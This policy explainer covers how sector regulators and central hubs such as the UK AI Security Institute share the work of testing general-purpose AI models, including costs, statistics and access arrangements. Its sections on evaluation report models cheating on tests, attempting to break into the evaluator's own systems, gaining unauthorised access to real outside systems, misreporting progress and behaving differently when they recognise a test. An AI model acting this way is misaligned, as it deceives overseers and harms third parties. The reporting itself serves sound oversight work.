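# Where technical evaluation capacity sits in hub-and-spoke AI supervision

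## What hub-and-spoke AI supervision is

In hub-and-spoke AI supervision, the regulators that already oversee banks, medicines or telephone networks also oversee the AI in their fields, with support from a central body. Suppose a bank, a hospital and a phone company all pay for access to the same AI model. The bank uses it to answer customers who have fallen behind on a loan, the hospital to summarise patients' notes, and the phone company to run its help line. Three regulators each ask whether the model is safe, but none of them supervises the company that trained it, which may well be abroad. Each regulator could run its own tests, repeating much of the others' work, or each could assume that another had already tested the model.

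The UK government described this difficulty in its AI regulation white paper of March 2023. It wrote that large language models, the kind used in chatbots, were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one model could quickly affect every product that firms had adapted from it.

### The terms

The hub is a central body that may coordinate AI supervision, test models for others, or do both. A spoke is a sector regulator that supervises one field, such as banking, telecoms or medicines, including the use of AI in that field.

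A general-purpose model is a model that can do many tasks and that firms build into many products. British documents often use "foundation model" for much the same thing. An AI system is the model as used in a particular product, together with its instructions, data, tools, safeguards and users. The bank, the hospital and the phone company therefore share one model but have three separate systems.

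Evaluation here means running a model or system on designed tasks to measure what it can do or how it behaves. It does not include reading the developer's documents or auditing whether the developer followed its own procedures. An organisation's evaluation capacity consists of the skilled staff, computing power, test material and model access it needs to evaluate models, and enough security to protect all of these.

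### Testing a model, testing a system, supervising a firm

Model evaluators test a model apart from any one product. They examine whether it can help a novice break into a company's network, how often it confidently states falsehoods, and how easily users can get round its refusals. The answers matter to all three buyers, so there is a good case for finding them once and sharing them. They are also hard to find, a point the Alignment Research Center made to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecoms and information policy. The center, a research group that had studied dangerous capabilities in AI, argued that testing only a model's intended use is not enough, and that evaluators should also test the model with further training and with whatever specialised tools are generally available.

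The hospital's system raises other questions, such as whether its summary of an eighty-page record leaves out an allergy. The answer depends on the instructions the hospital wrote, the state of its records, and whether a doctor checks the summary against the original. A model with excellent scores can fail here, while a mediocre one may do well enough if a careful doctor checks its work. NTIA noted in its 2024 report on AI accountability that firms further down the supply chain may retrain a model in ways that reduce or increase its dangers. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, had told the agency that audits before release may miss how a system behaves once people use it in a particular setting. A medical regulator has an advantage at this level because it knows what harm a missed allergy can do.

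Supervising a firm is a different task, and much of it involves no testing. The bank's supervisor asks whether the bank knows everywhere it uses the model, who checked the model, whether they were independent of the people who built the product, and what happens when the supplier replaces the model with a new version. These questions are useful, but a bank can answer all of them well and still rely on a model with a flaw that nobody at the bank could have found.

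NTIA wanted to hold both AI developers and deployers accountable. Developers know things about the model that nobody else does, while deployers control the setting in which it is used. The agency therefore wanted developers to tell deployers the model's intended uses, and deployers to report refinements and actual effects back. A sector regulator usually has authority over only one of the two groups.

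### Where the idea came from

The British version began as a plan to coordinate existing regulators. Under the 2023 white paper, they would apply five principles within their remits: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. The government's preferred option in its *UK AI regulation impact assessment* was to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles and to add central functions to support them. The assessment compared this with doing nothing and with leaving regulators to follow advisory principles by themselves.

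The centre would have seven functions: monitoring how the framework was working, helping regulators apply the principles consistently, keeping a register of risks across the economy, supporting innovators, educating businesses and the public, scanning for new developments, and keeping British rules compatible with those abroad. Testing general-purpose models was not among them. The UK government expected the monitoring function to assess the impact of large language models and said this would require technical skills, but it thought specific regulation of such models was premature. It had also found possible gaps in AI expertise at many regulators, and it asked in its consultation whether a pooled team of experts would be the best way to fill them.

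In its consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK government reported that it had begun to build the central function and was giving £10 million to improve regulators' AI capabilities. A separate new body, the AI Safety Institute, was to lead evaluations. Britain thus had one centre for coordinating regulators and another for testing models, and the link between them still had to be worked out. The government also conceded that highly capable general-purpose models posed particular challenges for its context-based framework, and it made a case for placing binding requirements on their developers later.

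The UK kept the basic design after a change of government. A Labour minister endorsed the sector-led approach in November 2025, with more emphasis than before on regulators promoting innovation (Bird & Bird, *AI regulation in the UK*). The legislative programme of May 2026 contained no standalone AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, has proposed a bill that would put a hub into law by creating an AI Authority to coordinate regulators, look for gaps and monitor systemic risks (Holmes, 2026, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*).

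In the United States, the idea had more to do with expertise from the start. In April 2023, NTIA asked the public how to make AI companies accountable, and by June it had counted roughly 1,447 written comments (NTIA, 2023). MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, wanted the country to rely on its existing sector regulators and equip them for AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’*, Google similarly favoured a central agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards body, "informing sectoral regulators", and opposed a Department of AI. The newspaper identified NIST's lack of enforcement authority as a weakness of this plan.

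In March 2024, NTIA called for accountability specific to each sector, together with what it termed horizontal capacity across sectors, and recommended funding for evaluations, including at the US AI Safety Institute (Axios, 2024, *NTIA calls for high-risk AI audits*). Three months later, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, recommended a "hub-and-spoke model" with a centre of technical expertise at an agency like NIST, because the issues in banking differ from those in pharmaceuticals or transport (Walker, 2024, *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*). That is a fair argument for keeping the spokes, though it comes from a company whose models such a hub would examine. The hub Walker describes advises other agencies and has no power of its own over developers.

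Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) has since proposed that an industry-funded regulatory organisation under federal oversight supervise the most advanced models, modelled on the body that polices American stockbrokers. This would put the technical centre outside government, where it could pay market salaries, which government agencies find hard to do. Its early audits would check whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework. Audits of the models against common standards would have to wait until such standards exist. Existing law, amended in places, would cover widely deployed AI below the frontier. Any plan for a new federal regulator faces resistance in Washington. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* notes that the White House's policy framework of March 2026 discourages creating one.

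### The case for one regulator

Poland's draft law, by contrast, gives AI supervision to a single commission, KRiBSI. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap* explains that Poland prefers a single supervisor because multiple agencies would compete for the same few experts. The commission has seats for the financial supervisor, the telecom regulator, the competition authority and the broadcasting council, to provide knowledge of particular fields that a general authority might lack. The European think tank interface treats the choice as a trade-off between pooled AI expertise and knowledge of the sectors in which high-risk systems operate.

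*Bridging the Expertise Gap* (von Knebel) finds that regulators struggle to recruit AI specialists because private employers pay more. Ireland has nonetheless chosen to spread supervision across many bodies. In March 2025 its government named eight, including the central bank and the communications and railway regulators, and said that more would follow. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026) describes the bill that places a new AI Office of Ireland at the centre. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that EU member states were having trouble coordinating their regulators and that capacity was one of the constraints.

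Poland's argument is strongest if every regulator has to test models itself. If another body does the testing, a sector regulator needs fewer specialists, perhaps only a handful who can read a technical result and see what it means for a bank or a hospital ward.

### Four ways to divide the testing

Three central bodies matter most here. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests leading models before and after release. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom* describes it as a research organisation inside the science department. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise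 most AI systems.

With or without such a body, there are four basic ways to share out the technical work.

| Who runs the tests | What the sector regulator does | Who works this way today |
|---|---|---|
| The hub | Uses the hub's results in its own field | The UK, where AISI tests leading models and regulators look at how firms use them |
| The firm | Reviews the firm's tests and challenges them | Bank supervisors, with the models that banks rely on |
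| An accredited laboratory | Audits the laboratory and acts on its reports | Telecom regulators, with phones and radio equipment |
| The sector regulator | Runs the tests itself | Regulators with sandboxes, in part |

Testing at the hub avoids the triple work in the opening example, but the results have to reach the regulators in a form they can understand. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says AISI's findings inform its day-to-day dealings with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts. That list doesn't include sector regulators, though they may still receive the findings. Regulators also need the power to act on the results. In a parliamentary exchange of May 2026 recorded by Westminster Brief, an MP called the reliance on voluntary commitments through AISI insufficient, and the minister replied first that regulation already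 applies to AI at the point of use. That answer is reasonable for the hospital's summaries but weaker for a flaw in the underlying model, because the regulator at the point of use may have no power over the developer.

Leaving tests to firms works well when a bank has built its own credit model and holds the data and code. If the bank instead uses a general-purpose model from an outside supplier, it may have only a connection to the supplier's servers and some documents. The bank can test its own loan assistant, and its supervisor can review that work, but neither will learn much about how the supplier trained the model.

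Laboratories need a definite standard to measure against. A phone has to keep its radio emissions under a numerical limit, but nobody has agreed on a comparable limit for a model that writes, codes and gives advice. The EU plans to have outside assessors, called notified bodies, assess certain high-risk AI systems before they reach the market. Lynch and Davis give December 2027 as the earliest date for the high-risk rules, under a timetable that the European Parliament approved in June 2026. The EU AI Office remains responsible for the general-purpose models underlying these systems.

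When a regulator does its own testing, the people who know the field best decide what to look for, but this arrangement also needs the most experts, for the reason the Polish drafters gave. A sandbox, in which a firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, is similar but does not require the regulator to build every test. Britain's financial conduct and data protection regulators had both piloted digital sandboxes by 2023. On paper, the AI Act goes further by requiring member states to give their authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources.

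Countries can mix these arrangements. A hub might test how useful the shared model is to hackers, while the hospital tests its own summaries and the medical regulator reviews the hospital's work. How well any mixture works depends on which bodies have the staff, computers, access to models and legal powers. The question is whether regulators in many separate fields, even with a hub's support, can assess the risks of a general-purpose model that none of them oversees.

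## What testing a general-purpose model involves and what can be shared

A hub saves money only where regulators would otherwise repeat one another's work, and much of an evaluation differs between a bank and a hospital. The closest thing to an agreed procedure is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It covers tests that a computer can mark, but not how to interpret the results. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) is older but broader, and includes the choice of harms to test for. Together, the two documents give eight steps.

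| Step | What it takes | Who can use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Define the harm | People who know the field, with security clearance if the harm is an attack | Everyone for hacking, one regulator for a missed allergy |
| Build the tasks | Subject experts, test designers, people to set a human benchmark | As above |
| Obtain the model | An agreement with the developer, secure computers | Everyone |
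| Elicit its abilities | Machine-learning engineers, a large computing budget | Everyone, if the tasks are common ones |
| Run repeated trials | Engineers, computing power, an isolated test environment | As above |
| Grade the answers | Experts to write a marking scheme and check the automatic marker | As above |
| Estimate uncertainty | A statistician | Everyone can use the method |
| Interpret | Someone who understands both the test and the field | Mostly one regulator |

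### From a harm to a set of tasks

An evaluator starts with a possible harm to people and works back to the model abilities that would bring it about. If the worry is that a novice could use the model to break into an electricity company's network, the prompts should sound like a novice's. AISI suggested taking them from recorded sessions between novices and AI systems. The prompts should also cover several branches of hacking, because AISI found that performance varied greatly between branches. This detailed work often draws on highly sensitive information about attackers. A national institute can have its staff cleared to see that information, whereas a medicines regulator would have little other reason to seek clearance.

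To test the hospital's summaries, the evaluator needs a ward doctor or a pharmacist instead, and the bank's supervisor will have no use for the resulting test.

The quickest source of tasks is a public benchmark, a ready-made set of questions with a fixed way of scoring. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide by CAISI in January 2026, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money. Most regulators fit that description. But benchmarks become less useful over time, because a developer may have trained its model on the questions, and once all the leading models score near the top, the scores no longer distinguish them. Some questions are also faulty. According to *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), an AI checker can audit a 500-task benchmark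 for about $200 to $400. One body could run the audit and share the results with all the others.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection to testing general abilities at all. A bank's credit-scoring model has one task, so an evaluator can hold back some past loans, have the model predict which borrowers defaulted, and count the errors. Another evaluator with the same data will get the same count. The paper argues that general-purpose models can't be tested this way. Developers train these models to predict missing words, but customers buy them for other purposes. Evaluators therefore test broad abilities such as reasoning, which are often only weakly linked to performance in an actual job. Wang and colleagues want regulators to focus on uses and impacts instead of on models.

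They seem to be right about the hospital's summaries, but the argument is weaker for hacking. A hacking test can closely resemble real conditions, for example by using a simulated company network, and the ability is dangerous whichever product the model is used in. Shared testing makes most sense for harms of this kind.

### Obtaining the model and drawing out its abilities

An outside evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer's consent and must keep the model secret. In 2024 AISI gave every company and every testing exercise a code name and let staff see only what their role required. If twelve regulators each had the same unreleased model, it could leak from any of them. Evaluators also have to check the version they are testing, because hosting companies sometimes serve the same model with materially different abilities. The International Network recommends comparing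 a few early results with the developer's published scores.

Some tests are themselves hazardous. In 2026 AISI gave AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) internet access during a hacking evaluation, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI then tightened its controls on internet access, began to monitor runs as they happened, and reassessed the design of the tests. A sector regulator without safeguards of that standard should not attempt this kind of evaluation.

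Once the engineers have access to the model, they begin elicitation, which means trying to bring out its full abilities. A model can score badly because it misunderstood the instructions or because its safeguards made it refuse, and such a score is weak evidence of its abilities. So the engineers reword the prompts, supply tools, train the model further on similar tasks, or switch the safeguards off. If they tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the reported score, that score will be too high. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests tuning on 70–80% of the questions and keeping the other 20–30% unseen until the final run.

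Test results depend on the computing budget as well as the testers' skill. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and an agent on a long task uses a great many. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) estimated the length of hacking task, in hours of skilled human work, that a leading model could complete four times out of five. The estimate was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly fourteen with 50 million. A regulator with a small budget would therefore tend to underestimate what a model can do, and could not tell this from the score alone.

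This does not hold in every field. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, the performance of every model AISI tested levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. A health regulator could therefore do more on a modest budget than one would expect from the hacking figures.

### Trials, marks and error bars

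The same model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so evaluators repeat each question. *Knowing When to Stop* treats 200 questions with ten repeats each, or 2,000 trials, as a representative evaluation. *EVA-Bench* (2026) tests voice agents, such as those a phone company might use on its help line. It runs 213 scenarios five times each, and 90 scenarios three times under each of three kinds of disturbance, for a total of 1,875 conversations per model. At four to five minutes each, that is at least 125 hours of conversation.

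Evaluators can avoid some of this. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) presents a free tool that ends the trials once an estimate is precise or stable enough. On public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. The tool is designed to keep running longer when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time. In a test for a dangerous ability, one rare success may be what the evaluators are looking for.

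A computer can mark multiple-choice answers, but open-ended answers need a marking scheme from someone who knows the subject, and usually a second model to apply it. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) estimates that a human reviewer would need 27 hours to go through 108 conversations with one chat product, at a cost of $540. An automated run took twelve minutes and cost 17 cents. The human estimate assumes $20 an hour, and a hospital doctor would cost more. However, the automatic marker is less reliable on fine judgements, which often matter to medical regulators, so experts still have to mark a sample by hand and compare their marks with the model's.

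Scores can also be wrong because the model found a way round the task. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. AISI said that in one of them it had accidentally made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. Someone therefore has to read the transcripts. They also contain information that a regulator would want and that a pass rate doesn't capture. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that of two models with similar pass rates, one may be more prone to disruptive actions or to misreporting its progress.

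Testing also requires a statistician. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report, show how a statistical model of the results can estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the sources of variation in the scores. The most common mistake, reading too much into a test with no failures, can be caught with simple arithmetic. If a bank's assistant had a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that it would complete 300 trials without a failure would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. At the usual 95% level of confidence, a test with that result cannot rule out a failure rate of about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses.

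As a rule of thumb, *N* trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/*N*. Even if a model completed all 1,875 conversations in a test the size of *EVA-Bench* without failing, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1,600 in a million. To rule out rates above one in 100,000, an evaluator would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty questions repeated ten times make 300 trials but cover only thirty situations.

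Records of real use would help in testing for rare failures, and developers have far more of them than anyone else. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method in which a new model picks up from real conversations with an earlier one, after the developer has removed identifying details. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot access such data because the conversations are private. A national institute with excellent engineers faces this problem just as a small regulator does.

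Someone then has to interpret the results. In 2024, AISI thought the science was too young for an evaluator to certify a system as safe, and it warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. One remedy is to give some people the model and others an ordinary search engine, then compare how well they do at a task. Such studies are slow, and AISI did not consider them practical for every danger. For a product in use, the interpretation also depends on the setting, such as whether a doctor checks the hospital's summaries.

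### When the model recognises the test

Tests are often recognisable, for example because the company in the scenario is obviously fictional or the prompt resembles a well-known benchmark. If a model responds to these cues by behaving differently, the result may be a poor guide to how it behaves outside tests. Asking the model or reading its reasoning does not settle whether it recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

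Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in agent safety tests with their decisions in comparable real work. All six had lower success rates in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they recognise a test. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but true and false descriptions of what the evaluation measured moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

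Another experiment from the same month suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illicit shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark. That line barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick trial on one task, and its author called the findings tentative.

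On this evidence, a model's awareness that it is being tested can make its results look better or worse, so an evaluator can't correct for it simply by marking the results down. Developers don't always measure the effect. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The company offered little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. More trials won't fix this, because they make the estimate more precise without making the test more like real use.

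### What an evaluation costs

The computing cost of an evaluation ranges from trivial to very large. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running one agent once through SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, costs several hundred dollars. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost had reached thousands of dollars for some models. Hacking evaluations can cost much more, and AISI reports that some evaluations of leading models now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

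Testing one model on a hundred tasks, with ten attempts at each, could cost roughly $25,000 to $1.25 million if each attempt used 50 million tokens. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* lists the prices for Claude Opus 4.7 as $5 per million tokens of input, $25 per million of output, and 50 cents per million of input that the system has already stored. An attempt would therefore cost about $25 if nearly all of its tokens were stored input, and $1,250 if all of them were output. The true figure is probably towards the lower end, because agents reread their own work a great deal.

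Figures for staff time are harder to find. In 2024 AISI described three levels of testing as an ideal it was working towards. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they found something worrying, a closer examination with hand-tuned prompts and some expert probing would take another one to two weeks. Full-scale attacks by experts, possibly with a study of human users, could take several weeks more. These times exclude most of the preparation. AISI designed and reviewed its tests and drafted the report of results before it began work on the model, because a developer about to release a product will not wait.

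### Sharing the bill

That preparation is the main economic argument for a hub. Suppose there are *n* regulators. An evaluation team has a fixed cost *F* each year for its staff, secure computers and stock of tests. It examines *M* new models a year at a cost of *v* each. Every regulator also needs some testing peculiar to its own sector, at a cost of *c*. If each does everything for itself, the total is

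*n*(*F* + *Mv* + *c*).

If a hub does the common part, each regulator still pays for its own sector's tests and has a new expense, *t*, for the people who deal with the hub and make sense of its results. The total becomes

*F* + *Mv* + *n*(*c* + *t*).

In an invented example, twelve regulators need tests of the same eight models each year. Testing has a fixed cost of £10 million, plus £0.5 million per model and £1 million per regulator for sector tests. If each regulator tests separately, the total is 12 × (10 + 4 + 1), or £180 million. If they share the fixed and per-model costs, each regulator also spends £0.5 million on liaison, and the total is 10 + 4 + 12 × (1 + 0.5), or £32 million.

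The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. The saving from sharing is (*n* − 1)(*F* + *Mv*) − *nt*, so the cost of sector tests doesn't affect it, and liaison would have to cost more than £12.8 million per regulator before sharing became more expensive. With the same figures, sharing would still be cheaper if the hub's common work didn't fully meet regulators' needs and each had to redo up to 88% of it.

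The £180 million figure is the weak point, because few governments would ever pay for twelve complete evaluation teams. Without a hub, most regulators would probably run only their own sector's tests, for £12 million in all, and leave the underlying model untested. Compared with that, the hub costs an extra £20 million a year and pays for testing that would not otherwise happen. This is still a respectable case for a hub, but the hub would not save £148 million.

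### When the one tester is wrong

If the hub overlooks a fault, twelve regulators overlook it together, and each may be more confident than it would have been alone. A common supplier of tests can cause a similar problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during hacking evaluations, all built by the same partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the open internet. A hub can also stop testing. After its own incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations and was ready to resume most of its evaluation work only around the beginning of October 2026, so any regulator that relied on those tests would have had to wait.

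Using more than one tester can reduce the chance of missing a fault. Suppose that each of three testers misses a certain fault 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. With the invented figures above, three complete hubs and the same liaison staff would cost £60 million, a third of the cost of separate testing.

But the mistakes have to be independent, and testers have good reasons to work alike. They draw on the same public benchmarks and may use the same model to grade answers. Many also use the same software, which the International Network encourages because it reduces programming errors and makes results easier to repeat. These shared tools improve each tester's work but make the remaining mistakes more alike. Suppose each tester still misses the fault 20% of the time, but half of those misses come from a blind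 spot that all three share. All three then miss it together about 10% of the time, some twelve times the 0.8% expected if their misses were independent. Even if only a tenth of the misses have a common cause, all three miss the fault about 2.6% of the time.

Joint exercises don't solve this. When AISI and CAISI evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in 2026, as AISI reported, they could pool their staff and compare notes, but a joint assessment doesn't provide two independent results. A second tester would be more useful if the two teams shared software but had different experts write their tasks and marking schemes, without seeing the other team's. Even then, if a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, three teams using different artificial tasks may all be misled in the same way. Correcting them will take evidence from real use, perhaps from the hospital's own records.

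## How evaluators get access to models

Outside evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access, and developers rarely give full access. The level of access limits what evaluators can find out.

### Four levels of access

| Access | What the tester can do | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send prompts and read the answers, as a customer would | How the product behaves with its safeguards on |
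| Interface without safeguards | Send the same prompts to a version that seldom refuses | What the model can do for someone who gets round the safeguards |
| Internal reasoning | Read the working text a model writes before it answers | How the model reached a result, including some kinds of cheating |
| Weights | Run, retrain and inspect a copy on the tester's own computers | What a thief or a determined expert could make of the model |

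Anyone with an account, including a medicines regulator, can use the public interface. It is suitable for checking the hospital's summaries, because the tester sees roughly what the doctors see. It is a poor way to test for dangerous abilities, because the tester can't tell whether a model that refuses to write an attack program is able to write one. The developer may also close an account that sends hundreds of hacking requests.

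Testers need access to a model without its safeguards to tell whether it is unable to do a task or the safeguards are blocking it. Suppose a model completes 3% of a set of hacking tasks through the public interface. If it completes 60% with its safeguards off, the safeguards are providing nearly all the protection, and the tester needs to know how easily a user could get round them. If it completes only 4%, the model is simply bad at hacking.

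Developers often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. The full text can reveal that the model looked up an answer it was supposed to work out, or that it suspected the task was artificial. This evidence is incomplete, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and together they make up the model. A tester who holds them can retrain the model on hacking material, measure activity inside it, and keep a frozen copy that the developer cannot alter. The tester can also keep the test questions hidden from the developer. This requires large computers and very good security, since nobody can recall a stolen copy. Companies that sell access to closed models are reluctant to release the weights. Other companies publish theirs, so a sector regulator, or anyone else with the right machines, could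 download such a model and retrain it without asking permission.

Short testing periods limit even evaluators with generous access. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that outside evaluators complain of inconsistent access and of testing periods measured in days. A few days would be enough for the automated tests that AISI described in 2024, but not for attacks by experts, for which it wanted weeks.

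### Access by agreement

AISI tests unreleased models under voluntary arrangements with the main developers. Governments and companies accepted the principle of such testing at the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. In October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind gave evidence to MPs on how they work with AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

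The American institute, now called CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and has since renegotiated them. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

Developers can benefit from giving government evaluators access to their models. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release, and a company would generally prefer to learn of these from a government laboratory than from a criminal's attack. Government testers may also have information about weapons or hostile hackers that no company is cleared to see. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI cannot compel anyone to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill.

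The developer therefore decides which models AISI sees, and this affects how much anyone can infer from AISI's results as a whole. If companies submitted eight models out of ten and kept back the two that worried them most, AISI could test all eight flawlessly and still give a misleading picture of the industry. There is no sign that companies have done this systematically, but a voluntary arrangement doesn't prevent it.

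These agreements are with central institutes, so a bank supervisor that wanted to know about an unreleased model would have to ask its national institute, negotiate its own access, or wait for the release.

### The White House review

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of powerful new models. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, the order promised a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a broader release. The order said the process would not become a licensing regime.

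The administration was already controlling releases by other means. The Commerce Department had sent an export-control directive to Anthropic, which withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in response. About two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users. Semafor described the request as part of a shift towards intervention. OpenAI planned a limited release, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI executives also noted that the voluntary framework did not yet exist. In July, Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

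Officials met technology companies on 4 August to settle the details. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that the review would apply only to closed models, which their developers tightly control, and that it was unclear how the government would enforce it. The White House finalised the framework that month but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

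The basic process is fairly clear. The developer of a closed model offers it to the government about a month before general release. Officials examine the model's security and may ask the company to release it first to a list of approved customers. Outsiders do not know what standard a model must meet, or what happens if the company and the officials disagree.

This is formally as voluntary as AISI's arrangement, but American developers have just watched the government use export controls against a competitor and will probably think hard before refusing. Britain has no comparable leverage over these companies.

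### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the report and its aftermath.

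A senior American official told Politico that the purpose was to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported this aim. The concern is reasonable because a model that is good at finding holes in software is dangerous until somebody has repaired them, and wider sharing makes a leak more likely. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so while British testers wait, British officials know less than American officials about an attack that both countries may face.

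The official also said that this had been American policy for every new frontier model. Leading developers had nonetheless let AISI test models before release. Both can be true if the American tests came first and left enough time for the British ones.

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI by the time Politico published. The company had announced that only a group of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing for the second time in a month.

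On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the White House. The Reuters version, carried by the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), interpreted the reversal as a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for the UK and reported that the British government was preparing to press for tougher security measures and international regulation.

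The Politico and Telegraph reports appeared seventeen days apart, but the interruption probably lasted longer, since Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report. The reversal allowed developers to share their models with AISI again but added no obligation to do so.

Even without a ban, an American review that comes first can leave too little time for a thorough British one. If a developer allows 30 days before release and US officials use the first 20, AISI has ten. By AISI's 2024 estimates, that is enough for automated tests with some checking, or possibly a quick closer look at one worrying result, but not for a study with human users. A British regulator waiting for AISI's findings would have to rely on less thorough testing or receive the results after the banks or hospitals it supervises had started using the model.

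### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

The UK's testers have no legal powers, which is common. Schwab's team examined nineteen national jurisdictions and the EU, none of which hosts any of the most advanced AI developers. They include France, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the UK, but not the United States or China.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read primary texts, including statutes, regulators' guidance, national strategies and unpassed bills. They ignored summaries and news reports. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised part of it, such as generative AI, or if it responded to risks specific to such models. From the 101 documents that qualified, the team extracted 382 provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a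 completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a result. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

Of the 382 provisions, 136 concern evaluation and verification, across sixteen jurisdictions. Ninety allow or require self-assessment, thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, and some allow either. Only six of the 136, about 4%, are in binding law, and the rest are in guidance, strategies and bills. Two of the six place a duty on the company that built the model, one in the EU AI Act and the other in South Korea's framework law on AI.

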